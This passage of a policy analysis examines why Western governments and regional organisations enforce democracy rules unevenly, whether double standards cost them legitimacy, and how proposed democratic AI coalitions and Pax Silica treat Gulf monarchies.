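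Their logistic model estimates a coefficient of −1.820 for American allies. The model works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A non-ally with an 18 per cent chance of sanctions has odds of 0.18 divided by 0.82, or about 0.22. For an American ally, the model multiplies those odds by e^(−1.820), or about 0.16, which gives odds of about 0.036 and a chance of about 3 per cent.

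The coefficient for a coup is 0.430, which means a coup multiplies the odds by about 1.54. The table applies both numbers to otherwise identical states.

| State | Yearly chance of US sanctions |
|---|---|
| Non-ally, no coup | 18% |
| Non-ally, coup | 25% |
| Ally, no coup | 3% |
| Ally, coup | 5% |

On these figures, an ally that has just had a coup is less likely to be under American sanctions than a non-ally that has not. The estimate probably reflects more than the alliance itself, which weakens it as evidence of favouritism. Because the model gives each country its own baseline, the result depends mostly on countries that gained or lost an American defence pact during the period, such as the former communist states that joined NATO, whose relations with the West were also improving in many other ways.

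The last row is also an extrapolation, because the model assumes that an alliance lowers the odds by the same proportion with or without a coup. The United States imposed sanctions after both of Thailand's coups, which would have been very unlikely under the model. One reason may be that the coup law gives officials less freedom than they have with most sanctions.

In the EU results, by contrast, a defence pact with at least one member state multiplied the odds of EU sanctions by about 1.9, enough to raise a 9 per cent chance to about 16 per cent. Schneider and colleagues call this surprising. EU sanctions need unanimity, so a single government could have vetoed them to protect its ally. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the EU generally shields its members' military partners.

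Other ties did seem to protect states from EU sanctions. Former colonies of EU members had about 15 per cent of the odds of being sanctioned that other states had. Countries that bought more EU exports also had lower odds, though this result was weaker. Former US colonies were more likely to face US sanctions, but that result comes from a few years of measures against the Marshall Islands, one of only four states in the category.

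The study also scored the severity of each set of sanctions by multiplying its cost to the sender by its cost to the target. A visa ban scores 1 and major trade sanctions score 25. Coups made both American and EU sanctions more likely but milder. This matches the American response to Thailand's 2014 coup, which was quick but mild. Being an ally had no clear effect on severity once the model included the other factors.

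To find which states the two senders had treated too leniently or too harshly, Schneider and colleagues predicted each state's treatment from its violations alone and compared the prediction with what happened. By this test, Western governments under-punished Egypt, and the United States wrongly sanctioned Cuba for 24 years. But it also implies that the EU should have sanctioned Bulgaria in 24 years of the period, although Bulgaria held competitive elections throughout the 1990s and joined the EU in 2007. This suggests the model is a poor guide to what individual countries deserved, even if its averages are useful.

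### Regional organisations and their members

Regional organisations are a different kind of enforcer because they judge their own members. Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, studied how such bodies in Latin America and the post-communist countries responded to electoral misconduct. She identified two obstacles to enforcement. Members may have geopolitical reasons to spare the offender, and they may be unsure what the offender did and how serious it was.

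The two obstacles reinforce each other, because a government that does not want to punish a useful neighbour can say the facts are unclear. Donno argues that election observers make this excuse harder to use by publishing evidence, which puts pressure on reluctant members. She found that enforcement was less likely in countries of high geopolitical importance and more likely where observers were present. The observers' reports also influenced the kind of penalty.

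Her findings suggest that sending observers is a practical remedy, since an organisation has control over that but not over a country's importance. The effect of observers is hard to isolate, though, because organisations may send them to countries they already care about, and a government planning to cheat may refuse to admit them.

In *Explaining the enforcement of democracy by regional organisations*, van der Vleuten and Ribeiro-Hoffmann (2010) reached a similar conclusion from case studies of the EU, the South American trade bloc Mercosur and the Southern African Development Community. They found that enforcement depended on the interests of each region's leading powers and on how much inaction would damage the organisation's democratic reputation with outsiders. Outside pressure failed when it clashed with another part of the region's identity.

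*Regional organizations and the politics of sanctions against undemocratic behaviour* (Palestini 2020) provides the best record of non-punishment. It covers 55 possible threats to democracy that came before regional bodies in the Americas between 1991 and 2018. The organisations took no punitive action in 36 cases and issued only condemnations in 11. Palestini puts the number of cases that led to sanctions at eight in one passage and six in another.

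Regional organizations have sometimes responded very differently to the removal of a president. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras after soldiers removed its president in 2009 but did not suspend Haiti after a similar forced removal in 2004. Mercosur suspended Paraguay after its congress quickly impeached the president in 2012 but did not suspend Brazil after its congress impeached Dilma Rousseff in 2016. Brazil has by far the largest economy in Mercosur, and Paraguay has one of the smallest.

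Palestini used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with an outcome across a modest number of cases. He tested whether the threatened state was weak, whether the threat was aimed at the sitting government or came from it, and whether the United States supported action. No single condition was enough to explain sanctions, but a combination of three was: a weak state, a threat to its sitting government, and no American support for punishment.

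The last part is unexpected because regional bodies are commonly thought to do what the regional superpower wants. The main example is Haiti in 2004. The United States favoured the departure of President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, but the Caribbean Community still suspended the interim government that replaced him. Small states acting together could enforce a democratic rule against American wishes, at least when the target was even weaker than they were.

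The finding is narrower than it sounds because Palestini's coding puts American indifference in the same category as opposition. The coding also gives condemnations most of the value of a sanction, and since there were so few actual sanctions, the result depends heavily on declarations. Venezuela, in 2017, was the only powerful state that a regional body suspended for its own government's conduct, and Mercosur acted only when Brazil, Argentina and the United States all wanted it to.

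Weakness and threats to incumbents explain much of this record without reference to bases or aid. Like the African Union, these bodies mainly protect sitting presidents. In a later study of the Americas, *Enforcing peoples' right to democracy*, Palestini and Martinelli (2023) attributed the inconsistent use of the region's democratic charter to regional institutions having too little independence from member governments.

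Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's long-running project on suspensions worldwide began with a 2014 conference paper, *The Punishment Phase*. In the version published in 2019, they argue that geopolitics and the organisations' own rules together help explain why some backsliding states lose their membership rights while others keep them. Palestini reports their finding that oil-rich states were less likely to be punished. The rules matter because they determine how hard it is to suspend a member. In the Americas, the Organization of American States needs a two-thirds vote, while other bodies with formal suspension clauses need every other member to agree.

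### Where the studies disagree

Most of these studies find that clear violations bring more punishment and that enforcers' interests reduce it, but they disagree about which interests matter. Von Soest and Wahman's working paper found no significant effect of oil production on Western sanctions, whereas von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that oil protected states from suspension. The findings may differ because the enforcers do. An oil exporter's neighbours may depend on it for cheap fuel or loans, while the United States and the EU can buy elsewhere.

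The findings on income conflict more directly. Von Soest and Wahman found that the United States more often sanctioned poor authoritarian states, but Schneider and colleagues found that American sanctions became somewhat more likely, and more severe, as a target's income per person rose. Schneider and colleagues included democracies and every kind of sanction, and they largely compared each country with itself over time rather than comparing rich dictatorships with poor ones.

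The estimates for coups also differ widely, from von Soest and Wahman's 50 points to the seven-point rise for a non-ally in the worked example above. Schneider and colleagues included coups against unelected leaders and counted sanctions imposed for any reason, many of them unrelated to coups. When they looked only at the start of American sanctions, coups no longer had a significant effect. Von Soest and Wahman's figure is more relevant to a clause that punishes the overthrow of elected governments.

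### Pressure and value that the data miss

Sanctions data record only public decisions, so they miss a phone call warning a general against a crackdown, a shipment that officials quietly delay, or a private promise that sanctions will end soon. Governments have more of these channels with their allies, so the data may make allies look less punished than they were. The data can also overstate punishment, since a token sanction that officials have softened in private still counts as a sanction.

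Strategic value is just as hard to measure. Alliances, trade, investment and United Nations votes are easy to count, but a state that lets the United States use an airfield may have no defence pact with it and may vote against it at the UN. None of these measures would capture Chad's value as a supplier of soldiers for other countries' wars. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller, so a weak result for strategic value does not show that it is unimportant.

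Governments also tend to choose targets that seem likely to yield, which makes the data harder to interpret. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2014) reports that most successful coups since 1991 have led to competitive elections, and that the states most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold them. If Western governments favour such states as targets, their sanctions will look more effective than they are, and their restraint towards stronger states may reflect a judgement about what would work. Researchers can distinguish that judgement from favouritism only if their models include good measures of both a state's vulnerability to pressure and its strategic value.

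The same problem affects estimates of what punishment achieves. Wahman and von Soest found in *Are democratic sanctions really counterproductive?* that democratic sanctions were associated with higher levels of democracy and more changes of leader in the targeted states. By contrast, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that suspension from an international organisation hurt a state's reputation but had no effect on its level of democracy or the time until its next election. Suspension usually takes away less than sanctions do, which could explain the difference. But if governments sanction regimes that are already close to collapse, some of them would have fallen anyway.

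The data also don't count states as targets if they give in early, for example by restoring an elected government after a private threat. Von Soest and Wahman think this is rare with democratic sanctions, because giving in usually means losing power, which few rulers will accept over a threat. Their finding that vulnerable states face more sanctions supports this view. If threats often worked, the most vulnerable states would yield first and face fewer sanctions.

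Most of these studies record when a penalty starts or whether one is in place, and pay less attention to the terms on which it ends. Lukas Grundsfeld's article on suspensions by 70 regional organisations between 1990 and 2024 distinguishes cases in which the state complied, the organisation gave up, or the result was a draw, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Article by Lukas Grundsfeld* (2026). A dataset that records only the suspension would group Gabon, which returned to the African Union under the general who had seized power, with countries whose coup leaders stood aside.

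## Whether double standards cost an institution its legitimacy

The African Union suspended Mali in June 2021, 18 days after letting Chad keep its seat. Critics of such decisions usually argue that an enforcer that spares one violator loses the right to punish another. They usually also argue that people and governments notice the double standard and withdraw their support. The first claim is moral and the second is empirical, and they need separate answers because a penalty can be fair and still cause resentment.

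The empirical claim is about perceived legitimacy, the belief among states or publics that an institution has the right to make rules and should be obeyed. Many commentators assume that hypocrisy damages this belief. A piece in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, called the idea an article of faith and doubted that anyone had proved it.

### Whether sparing one violator excuses another

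Philosophers treat the moral question as one of standing, the right to blame or punish someone. In her 2018 book *Economic Statecraft*, Cécile Fabre argued that American administrations lacked the standing to condemn Cuba's human rights record while the American penal system discriminated against African Americans. She thought Cuba's violations were worse, but that America's were bad enough to disqualify it.

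According to Nili (2024), in *Waving the Banner of Democracy*, Fabre's argument is more about attitudes towards dictatorships than about policies. It is therefore compatible with the view that a justified sanction stays justified. For example, the United States might have to stop lecturing Cuba but still be right to restrict trade with it.

Nili accepts this for some sanctions but not for all. He first rejects two common accounts of what is wrong with hypocrisy. On one account, hypocrites should correct their own faults before attending to other people's. That works better for individuals than for governments, which can have one office monitor foreign elections while another repairs the courts at home. On the other account, hypocrites treat the people they judge as inferiors. Nili replies that a judge who tries a prime minister for bribery need not claim to be better than him, and may only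 be denying that the prime minister is above the law.

His own account is about motives. A selfish man who finds a neighbour's teenage son frightened and in danger should take the boy home, even if he only wants to impress someone. But he should not volunteer to raise the boy for two years, because he would do it badly. Similarly, a government with poor motives can rightly cancel the visas of a corrupt elite, which takes a single decision. It should not impose crippling economic sanctions, because a government that does not care about the people affected is unlikely to check who is going hungry or change the sanctions when it should.

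A single penalty under a democracy clause can involve both cutting off aid and judging whether democracy has returned. Washington can stop a weapons grant after a coup without any particular goodwill, but it needs some to judge fairly whether the junta has since allowed a free election. Its generous finding on Thailand in 2019 shows how other interests can affect that judgement.

Nili writes mostly about democracies that fail to meet their own standards. An enforcer that spares an ally may not have broken those standards itself, but its leniency is still evidence about its motives. If officials defend elected government in Mali but not in Egypt, outsiders can reasonably suspect that the officials care more about something else.

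The equality objection is harder to dismiss when the complaint concerns uneven enforcement. In 1886 the US Supreme Court freed Yick Wo, a laundry owner whom San Francisco had jailed for working without a permit. The city had refused permits to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to nearly all other applicants. The court held that this unequal treatment made his punishment unlawful, whatever the ordinance required.

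However, Yick Wo had only done what the city allowed other people to do safely, whereas a coup has victims. Letting a second junta off because the first escaped punishment does nothing for those victims, who have a better claim that the enforcer should punish both. Mali's officers could fairly complain that the African Union had treated Chad better, but this did not entitle them to Mali's seat. Nili adds that people should take a complaint of hypocrisy more seriously from a regime's victims than from the regime itself.

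### How Americans react to countercharges

A government accused of breaking a rule often replies that its accuser does the same. In an online experiment in August and September 2021, 2,452 American adults read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a French presidential candidate. In the other, a foreign government mistreated refugees in detention centres. In both stories, the United States condemned the conduct and promised to punish it.

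Some participants then read that the accused government had declined to comment. Others read that it had accused the United States of a double standard and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed its account of American conduct. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each countercharge reduced support compared with no comment.

| American conduct cited | Approval of US criticism | Support for sanctions |
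|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No significant change |

Countercharges lowered approval by about the same amount whether they came from Russia (21 points) or Germany (22 points). Nearly a third of the fall seemed to come from doubts that the United States was sincerely committed to the principle it was defending, and about 12 per cent from doubts about its right to police other countries. These shares depend on strong statistical assumptions, but they fit Nili's view that complaints of hypocrisy are largely about motives.

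A second experiment, with 3,200 American adults in January 2022, tested US government responses to criticism. On election interference, no response won back support, not even a statement that the government had reviewed its own policies. On refugees, approval recovered by 11 points when the government said it had investigated the complaints and improved conditions, and by eight when it pointed to America's record of resettling refugees.

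The participants learned about the United States' own misconduct, whereas critics of selective enforcement complain that it spared another state. Sparing an ally could have a weaker effect, because it is less direct, or a stronger one, because the favouritism is more obvious. The experiments also recorded opinions straight after reading, and people may forget a countercharge long before their government decides on sanctions.

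### Publics outside the West

Americans' opinions matter for American policy, but an institution also needs support from countries that do not usually follow Washington. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. All of them read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. One group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and another read that the International Criminal Court had.

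The American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support sanctions. The Court's accusation had little effect overall, but it did significantly better than the American one.

Chaudoin and Lim explain this with a simple model of belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Russia is guilty, and expects American statements on such matters to be right only one time in three. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, an American accusation should lower her estimate to 43 per cent. If she expected American statements to be right two times in three, the same accusation would raise it to 75 per cent.

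The results broadly followed this pattern. The American accusation lowered belief in Russian guilt by about three to four points on a 100-point scale among people with below-average trust in the United States, and had no clear effect among those with more trust. People trusted the Court more than the United States in all four countries, by margins ranging from 5 points in India to 18 in Turkey. The accusation also reduced trust in the United States by about 1.5 points, which could make its next accusation less persuasive.

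These effects are small, and the experiment did not collect people's reasons for distrusting the United States. Those reasons could include double standards, American wars or the positions of people's own governments. The results still suggest that a democracy with a poor reputation would do better to let an international body make the accusation.

A double standard could also weaken support for the rule itself. Gruffydd-Jones's *The transnational impacts of American discrimination against minorities* found that Indians who read news of this discrimination in America became less supportive of minority rights and less concerned about minorities in India. This is more serious than losing faith in an enforcer, because only people who still believe in the rule have a reason to look for another enforcer.

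A 2024 survey of nine large countries, including Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, found widespread distrust of Western governments. In most of the nine, more people thought the United States frequently broke international rules than thought so of China, according to Eisentraut's *Standard Deviation*, a brief for the Munich Security Conference. In Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the United States also did worse than Russia. European countries did better than the United States almost everywhere, so people did not judge the West as a single bloc.

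Majorities in all nine countries said that a good leader criticises allies who depart from international rules, but they may not hold their own allies to this standard. Chaudoin and Lim cite a separate experiment in Turkey, the United States and Germany, in which people wanted allies punished less harshly than adversaries for human rights abuses. People can therefore resent another country's favouritism while wanting their own government to be lenient with its allies.

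### Sanctions by a body the target belongs to

If perceived legitimacy affects behaviour as well as opinion, governments should give in more readily to pressure from an organisation they belong to. Hellquist and Palestini (2021), in *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy*, give several reasons to expect this: members have agreed to the rules in advance, any of them could be the next target, and geography forces them to keep dealing with one another. A suspended junta will still object, but it will find it harder to dismiss the penalty as foreign interference.

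Africa is the best place to test whether double standards cost an institution its legitimacy, because Western governments and regional organisations both impose sanctions there. *In-Group We Trust, No More?* (Corda, 2026) examines democratic sanctions on African states from 1990 to 2021. It covers 261 country-years under such sanctions, but the main analysis uses only 174 because some data are missing. It counts partial successes and negotiated settlements as successes.

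The odds that sanctions would succeed in a given year were about four times as high when an African organisation took part. If sanctions without one had a 10 per cent chance of success, those with one would have about a 31 per cent chance. Severity, measured by whether the sanctions combined trade and financial restrictions, made no significant difference.

Togo is one of Corda's examples. When President Gnassingbé Eyadéma died in February 2005, his son Faure took power, bypassing the constitutional successor. ECOWAS imposed sanctions, and the African Union soon did the same. Faure stepped down within weeks and then won an election that spring. The African Union imposed no sanctions after a very similar succession in Chad in 2021.

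The success in Togo was also modest, since the regional organisations let Faure stand and his family stayed in power. Across her data, Corda found that sanctions with African involvement were more likely to improve political rights, such as competitive elections, than sanctions imposed jointly by outsiders alone, but were no better at improving civil liberties. She attributes this partly to regional organisations helping fellow members save face.

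The advantage of African involvement disappeared after 2014. Corda attributes this to the African Union losing legitimacy because it began to spare obvious violators, including Burkina Faso in 2014, Zimbabwe in 2017 and Chad in 2021. If she is right, this is the best statistical evidence that double standards make a democracy clause less effective.

But her data do not measure legitimacy, which she infers from who imposed the sanctions. Other things also changed at about the same time, such as the growing willingness of Russia and China to support isolated governments. The fall she estimates is so steep that there were probably almost no recorded successes with African involvement after 2014, which leaves few cases to explain. African organisations almost never acted without Western governments, so she could not test whether their sanctions work alone.

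Some later events fit her explanation poorly. In September 2015 the presidential guard in Burkina Faso seized power, less than a year after the African Union had chosen not to suspend the country. This time the Union suspended it immediately, and the coup collapsed within about a week, mainly because other army units marched on the capital. In June 2019 the Union suspended Sudan after security forces killed protesters, and readmitted it three months later when the generals agreed to share power with civilians. The generals took full control again in 2021. The Union's earlier leniency had not made its suspensions useless, though it is hard to know how much they contributed in either country.

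### The nuclear exemption for India

Nuclear export rules give a clearer example of a public exception. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 member governments, coordinates limits on nuclear exports. Governments formed it after India used imported civilian technology in its 1974 nuclear test. From 1992 its guidelines barred most sales of reactors and fuel to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless that country opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors.

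India did not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. It had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had tested weapons again in 1998, and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. But the United States wanted closer ties with India as China grew stronger, and in 2005 the two governments announced a plan for civil nuclear trade. On 6 September 2008 the Group exempted India from the rule, after members including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until India restated its promise not to test again. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection.

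India had never signed the treaty, so the waiver exempted it from an export rule rather than excusing a violation. Defenders could also point to a reason unrelated to India's strategic value, its fairly good record of keeping nuclear technology to itself. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, by contrast, had run a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the waiver named only India and set no criteria that another country could try to meet.

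Pakistan warned in July 2008 that the arrangement could fuel a nuclear arms race in South Asia, but it joined the consensus when the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved India's inspection agreement on 1 August. It also asked for a similar deal, so it objected more to being excluded than to the exception itself.

Pakistan did change its behaviour on one important issue, a proposed treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. In May 2009 it accepted a work programme at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that included talks on the treaty. It then blocked the talks, which it could do because the Conference works by consensus. Its diplomats argued that the exemption let India run its power stations on imported uranium and save its own for bombs.

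The exemption probably hardened Pakistan's position, but it was not the only cause. Pakistan had long wanted such a treaty to cover existing stocks as well as new production, because it believed India's were larger. It had also begun building a second plutonium reactor at Khushab before the American deal with India became public. Its argument about uranium concerned security, and would have applied even if Pakistan had thought the exemption fair.

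China also used the precedent. In 2010 it confirmed plans to sell Pakistan two more power reactors, although Pakistan did not meet the Group's inspection rule either. China defended the sale by citing an agreement made before it joined the Group in 2004. The United States objected, but its own effort to exempt India made the objection less convincing.

Other developing countries complained more than they acted. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries formed during the Cold War, were reluctant to oppose India, one of its founders. South Africa, which belonged to both the Movement and the Suppliers Group, let the exemption pass. At meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Movement continued to call for suppliers to deny nuclear goods to every state outside the treaty, a demand aimed mainly at Israel.

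Iranian officials called the US nuclear deal with India a double standard, but the dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment had started years earlier. Brazil and Egypt kept refusing a stricter inspection agreement, as they had before 2008. No country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in protest at India's exemption. The treaty still gave its members some assurance about their neighbours, and leaving would have hurt them far more than it would have hurt India or the United States.

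### From complaint to lost cooperation

A double standard reduces cooperation with an institution only if a government notices it, resents it and acts differently as a result. The surveys support the first two steps, at least for the public. It is harder to show that a double standard changes what governments do, because they have many reasons to complain about unfairness.

Complaints about double standards are sometimes a pretext. Eisentraut notes that when Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he cited NATO's bombing of Belgrade and the American invasion of Iraq. It is hard to believe that a better Western record would have prevented the invasion. The three states that left ECOWAS had also complained about its sanctions, but they had a stronger interest in escaping its election deadlines.

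In other cases the government cares more about benefits than fairness. No more than a third of people in any of the nine countries in the Munich survey thought that Russia generally followed international rules. Yet their governments mostly avoided penalizing Russia, and India bought large amounts of Russian oil. The oil would have been just as cheap if more consistent Western conduct had removed one of India's arguments for buying it.

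This is a common position for a non-aligned state, which avoids fixed membership in the US-led or Chinese-led camp. Its government can sincerely believe that Western countries are hypocritical and still make the decision for other reasons. Eisentraut says that such governments often use Western inconsistency to excuse their own unprincipled foreign policies.

A state can sincerely complain of double standards and still cooperate. In June 2024 the foreign minister of Mauritius, Maneesh Gobin, complained that nobody demanding respect for Ukraine's territory applied the same principle to the Chagos Islands, which Britain then controlled. But Mauritius had voted for the United Nations resolutions condemning Russia's invasion. A small country with a territorial claim benefits from a strong rule on territory, so Mauritius had good reason to keep supporting the rule while criticising how others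 enforced it.

Some governments would prefer no enforcement at all. Corda reports that early drafts of the African Charter on Democracy explicitly addressed leaders who break term limits, but Uganda and other states blocked the wording. If a government that helped weaken a rule later complains that others apply it unevenly, it probably does not want stricter enforcement.

What the complaining government asks for therefore matters. Pakistan wanted the same exemption as India, which the suppliers could have granted by widening the double standard. Mauritius wanted others to apply the rule to its case. Only a complaint like Mauritius's gives an institution reason to expect more cooperation if it becomes more consistent.

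Even a pretext can do damage if other people believe it. Americans in the 2021 experiment reacted to Russia's countercharge about as strongly as to Germany's. After Guinea's coup in September 2021, according to Corda, critics attacked the African Union and ECOWAS for the leniency shown to Chad, and the two organisations failed to secure an early election. She contrasts this with the pressure on Guinea's previous junta in 2009, which was followed by a return to civilian rule. But an aide had shot and wounded that junta's leader in December 2009, and the deputy who replaced him was far more willing to give up power, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the African Union's loss of credibility hurt it.

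### The case for partial enforcement

If double standards rarely drive governments away, a democracy clause might be worth keeping despite uneven enforcement. Its defenders can argue that coup plotters still have to consider the risk of punishment, and that some risk is better than none. The United States applied its coup law to 11 of the 18 events listed earlier, so an officer judging by that record would put the chance of a penalty at about 61 per cent.

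Most officers can guess how likely a democracy clause is to be enforced against their country after a coup. An Egyptian general in 2013 knew how much Washington valued his army, and a captain in a country with little strategic importance knows he has no such protection. Uneven enforcement can therefore deter coups in less important countries while doing little to prevent them in the most strategically valued ones.

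Double standards also have to be compared with the alternatives. Writing about the war in Gaza in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, Drezner asked whether American hypocrisy is worse than what other great powers offer. Eisentraut similarly thinks Western governments should reject the idea that an international order with double standards is no better than one with no standards. If the United States ended its double standard by dropping its coup law for everyone, an elected president in a small country would gain nothing.

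The evidence on whether anti-coup rules deter coups is mixed. Successful coups in Africa were much rarer in the two decades after 2000, when African leaders adopted their policy against coups, than in the four decades before. But outside powers were also backing rival factions less heavily after the Cold War, and many African economies were growing. These changes could have reduced the number of coups even without the policy.

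Coups became more common after 2020, although the African Union suspended every country where soldiers took power except Chad. This weakens the argument that the rule deters coups. It also weakens the argument that selective enforcement is to blame, because officers went ahead even though they could expect suspension almost everywhere. The penalty may be too small. Officers who attempt a coup risk prison or death for control of the state, so losing a seat at the African Union is unlikely to change their decision.

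Similarly, losing American aid after the 2006 coup did not stop Thailand's army from taking power again in 2014. A penalty already in force deters even less. Burkina Faso was still suspended from the African Union when Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew its military ruler in September 2022, so the union could not threaten him with suspension.

None of this proves that the rules fail to deter coups, because nobody can count the officers who considered one and decided against it. The evidence that pressure works after a coup is better. Marinov and Goemans found that it led to early elections in aid-dependent states, and in Togo Faure Gnassingbé stepped down temporarily. Pressure can produce these results even when the enforcer does not treat every country alike.

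Democracy clauses do require other governments to keep taking the rule seriously, and this may depend on how the enforcer makes its exceptions. The United States acknowledged that its coup law applied to Gabon when it issued the waiver. Its refusal to decide on Egypt cast doubt on what the law covers, which gives the next junta an argument. No experiment has compared a waiver with a refusal to decide. But Americans in the 2022 experiment were more forgiving when their government admitted its faults over refugees, and Eisentraut recommends the same openness when Western governments cannot be consistent.

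## AI coalitions of democracies and their Gulf partners

A democracy-restricted AI regime is an international arrangement for governing or sharing advanced AI that admits only democracies. None exists yet, but several people have proposed one or something close to it, mainly to stop dictatorships, above all China's, from controlling the most capable systems. But building those systems takes vast amounts of money and electricity, which the Gulf monarchies can supply. The United States and its AI companies already work closely with them, so a coalition of democracies would have strategically valued partners from the start.

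### Whom three proposals would admit

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on democracies to form a coalition that would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. For example, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop officials from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's.

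Amodei's test for joining the coalition concerns how a government uses AI rather than how it came to power, so a monarchy could join without holding elections. It would still struggle to pass honestly, because Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, and that offers little protection where the ruler controls both. He does not mention the Gulf, or specify who would decide whether an applicant passes or how the coalition would expel a member that stopped complying.

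In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) discuss the Gulf at length. They want democracies to host most of the data centres that supply computing power. Their coalition would be a loose network without a formal structure, so it would have no admission rule to break. The partners they have in mind include Australia, Canada, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

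They think the United States should also work with the Gulf states, but not rely on them too heavily. They cite those governments' close ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and the danger of war. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

Phillips-Robins and his co-authors also suggest using export rules to steer advanced chips towards democracies. One model they mention is the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The 18 partners in the top tier were all democracies, but being a democracy did not guarantee a place there. India, Israel and Poland were in the capped tier below, along with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

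The most detailed proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group Forethought published as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The English-speaking founders already share intelligence with one another, and Forethought considers the others essential to the supply of advanced chips.

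Any other government, including China's, could then buy a stake and join. A country could also stay outside in "good standing" if it did not train very large models without permission and did not attack members. That country would receive a share of the profits and paid access to some of the project's models. Neither route requires a country to be democratic.

Forethought wants democracies to stay in control, partly because it thinks their leaders are less likely to want a dictatorship. It relies on voting shares to keep them in control. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes follow equity, and a major decision, such as excluding an applicant, needs two-thirds of the vote. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders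 together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass one. But if a Gulf state bought 15 per cent, the United States could reach the same total with that state's votes and none from the other founders.

Forethought's main proposal prevents the United States and a rich monarchy from outvoting the other democracies by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. Its draft treaty leaves that requirement out, so the other democracies might be unable to stop them. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the biggest Gulf sovereign wealth funds could plausibly raise 15 per cent of that, or $150 billion.

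| Proposal | First members | Later members | Treatment of undemocratic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "Ideologically aligned democracies" | Countries that meet the coalition's standards | May join if they reject AI-powered repression |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | The United States and democratic allies | No formal membership | Gulf states are useful partners but a risky place to concentrate data centres |
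| Forethought | Nine named democracies | Any country that buys equity and accepts the rules | May join, or stay outside in good standing |

None of the proposals includes a way to remove a founder that stops being a democracy, and neither does NATO's treaty. Forethought's proposal includes physical safeguards against its most powerful member, the United States. Every founding government could shut down the project's data centres, and each would hold an encrypted part of the finished models. These measures would work even if the United States used its votes to block a formal penalty.

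### Pax Silica's members and declarations

The main AI coalition the United States has built is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI needs. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

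The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". A slightly different version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also mentions "trusted technology" and "free enterprise". The declaration is not legally binding and does not require signatories to be democracies.

Qatar and the Emirates joined the group in January 2026. American officials presented it as a "coalition of capabilities", in which countries earn a place by what they contribute. The two Gulf states could contribute cheap energy and a lot of money. Their lack of elected governments did not keep them out, just as it had not kept three Gulf monarchies from becoming major non-NATO allies.

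By August 2026 ITIF counted 25 signatories. That matches the countries known to have signed if the EU, which also signed, is left out:

- the seven founders;
- Qatar and the Emirates;
- India, Kazakhstan and the Philippines;
- Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal and Sweden;
- Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Paraguay.

Freedom House rates three of Pax Silica's 25 signatories as "Not Free": Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. Other counts of its members differ because they include partners that have not signed, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan. Canada, one of the world's freest countries, attended the launch but has not signed. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

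The EU also signed the declaration, although it contains nothing like the EU's usual essential elements clause. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) refers only to coordination among "trusted allies and partners". The EU did not break its own rules, since the declaration is not a treaty that grants trade benefits. But it joined the Emirates in this group while the two were still negotiating which political conditions to include in their own agreement.

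Pax Silica also has no rule about how members treat their people after joining. In November 2026, police in the Philippines used force against demonstrators who opposed the initiative. Kapatid, a support group for political prisoners, said that one day's arrests had raised the number of political prisoners from 551 to 857. The Pax Silica declaration gave other members no basis for suspending the Philippines.

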